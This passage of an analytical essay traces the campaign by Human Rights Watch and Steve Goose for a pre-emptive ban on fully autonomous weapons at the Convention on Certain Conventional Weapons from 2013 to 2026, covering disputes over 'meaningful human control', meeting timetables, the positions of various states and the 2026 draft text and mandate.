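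Crootof argued that governments gave up little by banning blinding lasers, because they could still use lasers to aim, to kill, or to dazzle an enemy temporarily, as US forces did in Iraq. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, could react faster than any person and operate where no person would survive. She compared them to crossbows and submarines, which governments had tried and failed to ban. She noted that the only other pre-emptive ban people commonly cite covered projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. That ban did not prevent the use of poison gas in the First World War, and the ICRC used photographs of soldiers blinded by the gas to campaign against lasers.

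Human Rights Watch was mostly explaining why a ban would be good, while Crootof was asking whether governments would agree to one. If a weapon could transform warfare, governments have more reason to ban it but are less willing to do so. Crootof is more convincing on whether they would agree, though not on every point. Landmines failed at least one of her conditions, because armies already relied on them, yet most governments banned them. She also thought violations would be hard to spot because autonomy is hidden inside a machine, but Stuart Russell had told the April meeting that inspectors should be able to tell from a weapon's hardware or software whether it allowed meaningful human control.

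Crootof wanted a new framework convention to regulate the weapons, and she supported Human Rights Watch's request for a GGE.

Goose's prediction of a ban within a few years was wrong. He was still calling for one in December 2021, and in September 2026 governments had a draft text but no treaty.

### Did the weapons already exist?

A ban can only be pre-emptive if nobody has the weapon yet. Goose wrote in 2014 that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", and Human Rights Watch repeated this in the laser memorandum. Britain said in April 2015 that they "may never exist". Crootof, however, wrote that autonomous weapons were "in development and in use today".

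Much of this disagreement came from definitions. Crootof's definition covered any weapon that can select and attack targets independently. Human Rights Watch counted only weapons that do so without meaningful human control, and Goose called the rest "precursors" and said the Campaign was not trying to ban them. His examples included South Korea's sentry robot and Mantis, a system Germany had deployed in Afghanistan to shoot down incoming rockets. He admitted that the degree of human supervision over Mantis was unclear, which means he could not be sure that it was only a precursor.

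On 14 April 2015, CNAS told delegates that "we already have weapons that can select targets without human intervention". But three days later, it said in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015) that autonomous weapons "generally do not yet exist". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *Second multilateral meeting opens* (2015) that the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and Britain were using autonomous weapons with "various degrees of human control".

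The word "pre-emptive" was therefore accurate only if people still had meaningful control over all of these systems. Governments can still ban a weapon after a military fields it without that control, but the landmine ban then becomes a closer precedent than the ban on blinding lasers.

### When is a duty of control a ban?

Goose could argue that governments calling for human control were already calling for a ban, because Human Rights Watch put human control into its definition of the weapons. On 13 April 2015 he told them that "if you require meaningful human control, you are banning fully autonomous weapons", according to Human Rights Watch's text. Four days later, at the Campaign's side event, he explained that a ban is a negative obligation not to develop, produce or use something, while a duty to keep meaningful human control is a positive obligation. "But the result is the same," he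 said (Human Rights Watch). By November he was calling the two "identical".

If a fully autonomous weapon is defined as one without meaningful human control, then requiring states to always keep such control amounts to a ban on using these weapons.

There is some precedent for writing law this way, as Docherty told the GGE in April 2018 in remarks that Human Rights Watch published. She cited a 1907 convention on sea mines, which made an exception for mines that become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. She also cited the 1997 treaty that bans landmines that a victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by command. The landmine example fits well because the ban depends on whether a person decides when the mine explodes. Her other examples, chemical and biological weapons, fit less well, because people choose the target of a chemical attack but cannot control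 where the gas goes afterwards.

A duty of human control is less clearly the same as a ban for development and production. A state could build a weapon capable of full autonomy, store it, and promise to use it only under human control. It would meet a duty about use but break the ban that Goose wanted. Governments came to treat use as a separate question from development and production. China later called for a treaty against using the weapons but not against developing or producing them, according to Human Rights Watch.

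Whether a duty of human control is the same as a ban also depends on how much control counts as meaningful. CNAS agreed that people must stay involved in lethal force. It said they need enough information and time to judge that an attack is lawful, and must be able to call a halt when a weapon is no longer appropriate. But it did not think this required "real-time supervision", which many existing weapons, such as cruise missiles, do not have. By that standard, a commander might keep control over a weapon that chooses its own targets within set limits, in which case a duty of control would permit the weapon.

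Article 36 wanted control over every individual attack, a stricter standard, but it still expected the duty to prohibit "certain weapons systems, or certain uses of weapons". It argued that the user has less control the longer a weapon operates, the wider the area it covers, the looser its description of a target, and the more people and objects nearby match that description. A duty of control might allow a commander to send a weapon to look for tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes, but forbid sending the same weapon over a crowded town for a week. Goose's ban would apply to the weapon itself, and he had told the lawyers that armies would never keep such weapons to limited missions.

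By April 2018 the Human Rights Watch speaker, probably Goose, had added a condition, saying that the duty and the ban were "two sides of the same coin—if the human control is truly meaningful" (Human Rights Watch). Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) later called for a treaty that would both require human control and ban weapons that operate without it. Including both rules is safer, since each covers cases that the other might miss.

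### The dispute over definitions

Some governments objected to the phrase "meaningful human control". France found it "too vague" in April 2015 and thought predictability might be a better subject. India said its doubts had "deepened" since the previous year. Switzerland said words such as "meaningful" and "adequate" had no meaning by themselves. Pakistan, one of the firmest supporters of a ban, was "equally confused" by the concept, so doubts about the phrase did not always mean opposition to a ban.

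The United States preferred "human judgment" to "meaningful human control". It said that the second phrase was ambiguous or could be read too narrowly, and that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's development, acquisition and use. This places much of the human role before any attack, whereas Goose wanted human control over each attack. In November 2015 the US delegation called meaningful human control "too narrow" and tantamount to a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will. The delegation agreed with Goose that requiring such control amounted to a ban, but treated this as a reason to reject the phrase. Goose may have made his own position harder by equating the two, because governments that liked human control but did not want a ban now had a reason to avoid the phrase.

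Goose answered the calls for definitions from his experience of earlier treaties. He told delegates on 13 April that definitions are "inevitably the last thing agreed to" when states negotiate on a weapon, because the definition decides what the treaty covers. He said it was too early for legal definitions but not too early to consider a ban. Minor (2015), in *Prohibiting autonomous weapons systems*, a blog post that Article 36 republished, called the objections a "stalling tactic". She pointed out that "unacceptable harm" was ambiguous but had still been a useful starting point for the cluster munition talks.

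States can begin negotiating without a finished definition, but Goose also told governments that if they supported human control, they already supported a ban. That claim depended on a definition they had not yet agreed. South Korea said that states would need common understandings before any ban. The lack of a definition was also a problem for the other side. India asked how a state relying on reviews would know when gradual changes to an existing weapon had produced a new one that it had to review. *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley 2015) reported that the week ended with wide agreement that controlling the weapons mattered, but no agreement on how to do it.

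### Was it two-thirds?

Goose told delegates on the first day of the April 2015 meeting that "by my count, nearly two-thirds" of government statements had cited the need for meaningful human control. At the side event that Friday he said "two-thirds", but that count also included statements calling for "effective" or "adequate" control.

Wareham's report for the Campaign gives a lower figure for the exact phrase. By its count, 18 of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate (56%) expressed interest in "meaningful human control". Its footnote names 19 countries, but one is Greece, which is not among the 32 speakers in the report or in Reaching Critical Will's list.

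Two-thirds of 32 is about 21, so Goose needed roughly three more countries. The wider wording could account for them. The United States spoke in its opening statement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and France called meaningful human control too vague. Counting both as references to human control gives 20 of 32, or 63%, and one more country would make it about two-thirds. Goose did not name the countries he counted, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, his total included governments that had mentioned control without supporting what he meant by it.

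The 18 made up a fifth of the 90 countries that attended the meeting. The day after the opening debate, China warned delegates not to assume that states that had not spoken were in favor.

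## What timetable did he press for, and what did governments decide?

Goose wanted a ban within a few years, so at each CCW meeting he asked governments for more days of talks and a mandate to work towards negotiations. Governments continued the talks, but allotted less time than he asked for and never agreed to negotiate a treaty. The requests in this table come from speeches that Human Rights Watch published. Goose gave, or probably gave, every speech except the last.

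| Meeting | What Human Rights Watch asked for | What governments decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Five days of talks in 2014 | Four days |
| November 2014 | Two or three weeks in 2015 | One week |
| April and November 2015 | A formal GGE in 2016, with three to four weeks of meetings | Another informal week |
| August and December 2016 | A GGE with three to four weeks in 2017, leading to negotiations | A GGE with two weeks in 2017, of which one took place |
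| November 2017 | At least four weeks in 2018, and Protocol VI by the end of 2019 | Ten days in 2018, under the existing mandate |
| December 2021 | A new treaty | No negotiations |

### Three to four weeks a year

Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted Goose calling the first decision "a major leap forward". A year later, governments were arguing over whether the 2015 meeting should last four or five days and whether it should have official documents. According to the text Human Rights Watch published, Goose told them they should be debating "two weeks vs. three weeks" and saw a "striking disconnect" between how complicated they said the subject was and how little time they gave it.

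He based his figure on the CCW's history, in which, he said, an issue had progressed only when governments gave it at least three to four weeks in a year. On the last day of the April 2015 meeting, the Human Rights Watch speaker added that with less time "the CCW wheels tend to spin around and around", and urged delegates, "don't go slow and don't aim low."

Governments that want a treaty will also set aside the time to negotiate one, so the pattern does not show that extra weeks produce a treaty. Goose came close to making this point in August 2016, when he told delegates that four weeks would be "standard practice when the CCW begins to take an issue seriously" (Human Rights Watch's text). CCW talks on cluster munitions had seven weeks in 2008 and still ended in 2011 without a protocol. In 2021 the GGE on autonomous weapons met for about four weeks and could not agree on a recommendation.

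Goose also objected to the purpose of the talks. The informal meeting of April 2016 recommended a formal GGE, which he welcomed, but the group was only supposed to propose "options" for future work. "We all already know what the options are," he said, and delegates "could put them on paper in an hour or two". He wanted the GGE to spend 2017 preparing for negotiations, which would start in 2018 and last one or two years. In December 2016, according to Human Rights Watch, he told the Fifth Review Conference that a GGE was the "only credible outcome" and that governments should expect it to lead to negotiations.

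The Campaign asked for less. According to Wareham, one of its three priorities for November 2017 was for states to keep the existing list of topics and commit to identifying options, including the outcome each state preferred. She considered it a success that states kept the mandate. The mandate did not require governments to say which option they wanted, although that would have made a list of options more useful.

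### "The CCW is failing"

The Fifth Review Conference created the GGE and gave it two weeks in 2017, twice as long as the earlier meetings. But the CCW ran out of money because governments had not paid their dues. It postponed the first session from April to August, and its president, the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, then cancelled it. Brazil, which had paid nothing since 2010, owed most of the debt. It paid later that year, after an appeal from the Campaign, and the group met for one week in November. At that meeting Brazil called for a ban for the first time.

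"I am pained to have to say that the CCW is failing," the Human Rights Watch speaker, probably Goose, told the meeting. The speaker complained that delegates were "treading water" and asked when the CCW would move from "talk shop or graduate seminar to action". Academics and other outside experts were taking up time that the speaker thought governments should spend deliberating among themselves. The speaker wanted a negotiating mandate by the end of 2018 and Protocol VI a year later. In April 2015, Human Rights Watch had hoped the protocol would be finished by the end of 2018.

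Wareham said few governments asked for more than two weeks of meetings in 2018, mainly because of the cost. The GGE's chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, said that from a national perspective he shared the disappointment over the draft report and hoped it would sharpen the next year's discussion.

### A second request, on incendiary weapons

In most of these speeches Goose also asked governments to strengthen Protocol III. It bans dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft on targets in civilian areas but has weaker restrictions on firing them from the ground. It also covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, which leaves out many that contain white phosphorus. Goose wanted governments to ban all use of incendiary weapons in civilian areas and define the weapons by their effects, though he preferred a complete ban.

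Besides the 1990s talks on lasers and landmines, Goose cited a more recent case in which the CCW handled two subjects together, explosive remnants of war and antivehicle mines. This precedent is weaker because the antivehicle mine talks never produced a protocol. He was also asking governments to spend time on Protocol III, which covers incendiary weapons, when they were barely willing to give killer robots a week. They discussed the protocol at their 2017 annual meeting but did not open it for amendment.

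### Who wanted to move faster?

Wareham reported that at least a dozen states, not including Britain, backed a formal GGE in April 2015. Austria said a GGE would give the work "a more authoritative basis". Germany wanted one "to discuss and propose transparency measures", which fell far short of the ban Goose wanted. The United States would accept either a GGE or more informal meetings, and France wanted to renew the mandate unchanged. A government's support for a GGE was therefore a poor guide to whether it would accept Protocol VI.

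Only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Canada, France, Japan and Britain said they had no plans ever to acquire them, but none supported a ban. Wareham called a ban the "logical conclusion" of their position, though a government can decide not to acquire a weapon and still not want a treaty that would prevent it from doing so later.

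The first five states to back a ban, in 2014, were Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined in April 2015, and Argentina, Panama and Peru on the first day of the Fifth Review Conference. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda brought the total to 22 in November 2017. No permanent member of the Security Council was on the list at that point. The growing list helped the campaign politically, but the consensus rule still allowed any one state to block a decision.

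The governments that wanted to go slowly gave two main reasons. The first was that states did not yet understand the subject well enough to make law about it. In April 2015, the US delegation pointed out that this was only the ninth day the CCW had spent on the subject and that "many unanswered questions" remained. France said it was "too early to say" whether the weapons could comply with the law, because much would depend on where forces used them.

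The other reason was that a ban might rule out benefits nobody could yet foresee. Israel asked states to keep "an open mind" about the "possible positive capabilities" of systems that could take many forms. In 2017 it called for a careful and incremental approach, citing the systems' "futuristic nature" and the differences of opinion about them.

Goose complained in November 2015 that the states resisting a GGE had offered only "vague statements that it would be premature" (Human Rights Watch's text). He suspected that some wanted to drag out the talks "for year after year after year". This was unfair to those who had given reasons for caution. But governments that needed to understand the weapons better had a reason to meet for longer, and the United States did support more meetings in 2016 to allow enough time. Goose's complaint was strongest against governments that called the subject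 too complicated for a treaty but allowed only a week to discuss it.

### Transparency, best practices and codes of conduct

Some governments proposed agreements short of a treaty. When several of them suggested "best practices" in November 2014, Goose replied that "the best practice is no acquisition and no use". In April 2015 the Human Rights Watch speaker was more receptive to transparency and wanted governments to explain how they kept human control over their most autonomous existing weapons, but said transparency was "not nearly enough" on its own.

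France and Germany made the most developed proposal in 2017, for a non-binding political declaration followed by a code of conduct. The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported it. Human Rights Watch's speaker said there might be "useful aspects" to such proposals, but that they all seemed to "pre-suppose the pursuit of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and would slow progress towards a ban.

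India, which did not support a ban, had raised a similar objection in 2015. According to Wareham, it warned that delegates would be "legitimizing the production of these weapons" if they talked only about transparency. The objection is strong against a guide to reviewing autonomous weapons, which is useful only to a state that might acquire one. The United States insisted that the document it proposed in 2015 would not endorse the weapons. A political declaration need not presuppose the weapons, since governments could use one to promise not to build them.

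Goose also worried about delay. That worry assumed that governments might agree to a treaty if nobody offered them something weaker. In November 2017, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States strongly opposed even discussing a political commitment. PBS SoCal's *U.S. Opposes a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots* (2021) reported that by December 2021 the Biden administration was proposing a code of conduct. The United States had changed its position, but it now supported a kind of agreement that Goose had rejected.

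### From 2018 to the call to leave the CCW

In August 2018, Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States blocked calls to move to treaty negotiations, according to UNA-UK, a British member of the Campaign. Governments cut the GGE's meetings to seven days in 2019. That year they endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The pandemic disrupted the 2020 meetings.

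The group's last session before the Sixth Review Conference ended in December 2021 with no recommendation on what to do next. Human Rights Watch (2021) named Russia, India, Israel and the United States as the "primary blockers". UNA-UK included Britain among the states that used the consensus rule to stop progress. On 17 December the Review Conference also failed to agree to start negotiations. In a Human Rights Watch (2021) release, Goose called the lack of a substantive outcome "wholly inadequate".

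By then Goose was looking outside the CCW. In April 2015 the Human Rights Watch speaker had called it "clearly the proper focus at this time", and the November 2017 speech still included the line "we do not want the CCW to fail". Before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a paper identifying two other possible routes, an independent process and the UN General Assembly. Goose took the same view in his Euronews interview during the conference.

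No single government could block a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, but the states most likely to build the weapons could refuse to join. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind them, but it would still be worth having if the stigma of a ban restrained them, as Goose hoped.

### The General Assembly and the draft text

Governments also took the subject to the General Assembly while continuing to discuss it at the CCW. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, asking the UN Secretary-General to gather states' views and report back. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the report drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, and a research project of the Campaign found that 47 of the submissions supported some form of prohibitions or regulations. In 2025, 156 states supported another resolution, but neither vote started negotiations.

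In 2023, the CCW gave its expert group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let governments work on the wording of rules before deciding whether to make them binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft from session to session. The group met for about two weeks a year, less than Goose had thought necessary for progress, and produced far more detailed text than any earlier CCW meeting on the subject.

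In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was ready to be a basis for negotiations. They included France and Germany, which had called a ban premature in 2017, but not Britain, as Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* pointed out. A year later the number had risen to 76, including 70 CCW members, more than half of the total membership. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives these figures and also counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument. Neither number is comparable with the 22 states of 2017, because those states had called for a complete ban.

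The draft prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. Bonnie Docherty praised its provisions on human judgment and control in her 1 September statement, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Under these provisions, a responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, and armed forces would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Only a person could change the weapon's targets or mission, and people would have to be able to switch it off.

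Docherty wanted prohibitions on weapons that target people and references to human rights law, but said these changes could wait for negotiations. Goose had been less willing to compromise in November 2015, when he said that "partial regulations or restrictions will not work", but Human Rights Watch was now urging governments to start from a text consisting largely of restrictions.

Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a final version on 5 September 2026. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign's current name), accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully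 reflect the group's progress, but was still "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations".

### The Seventh Review Conference

Governments had the chance to launch negotiations in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said humanitarian law already governed the weapons.

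Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the wording changed. Most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its main terms were in square brackets, which marked disputed text. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

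Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a Geneva group that has criticised the opponents of negotiations, and his account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But Jurist reported the same result and also attributed the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The GGE has a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

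The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The new mandate goes further than a list of options because it requires the group to write an instrument. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Løvold concluded that states wanting legal rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. If those states stay in the CCW, Russia or the United States can still refuse a binding protocol when the drafting ends in 2028.
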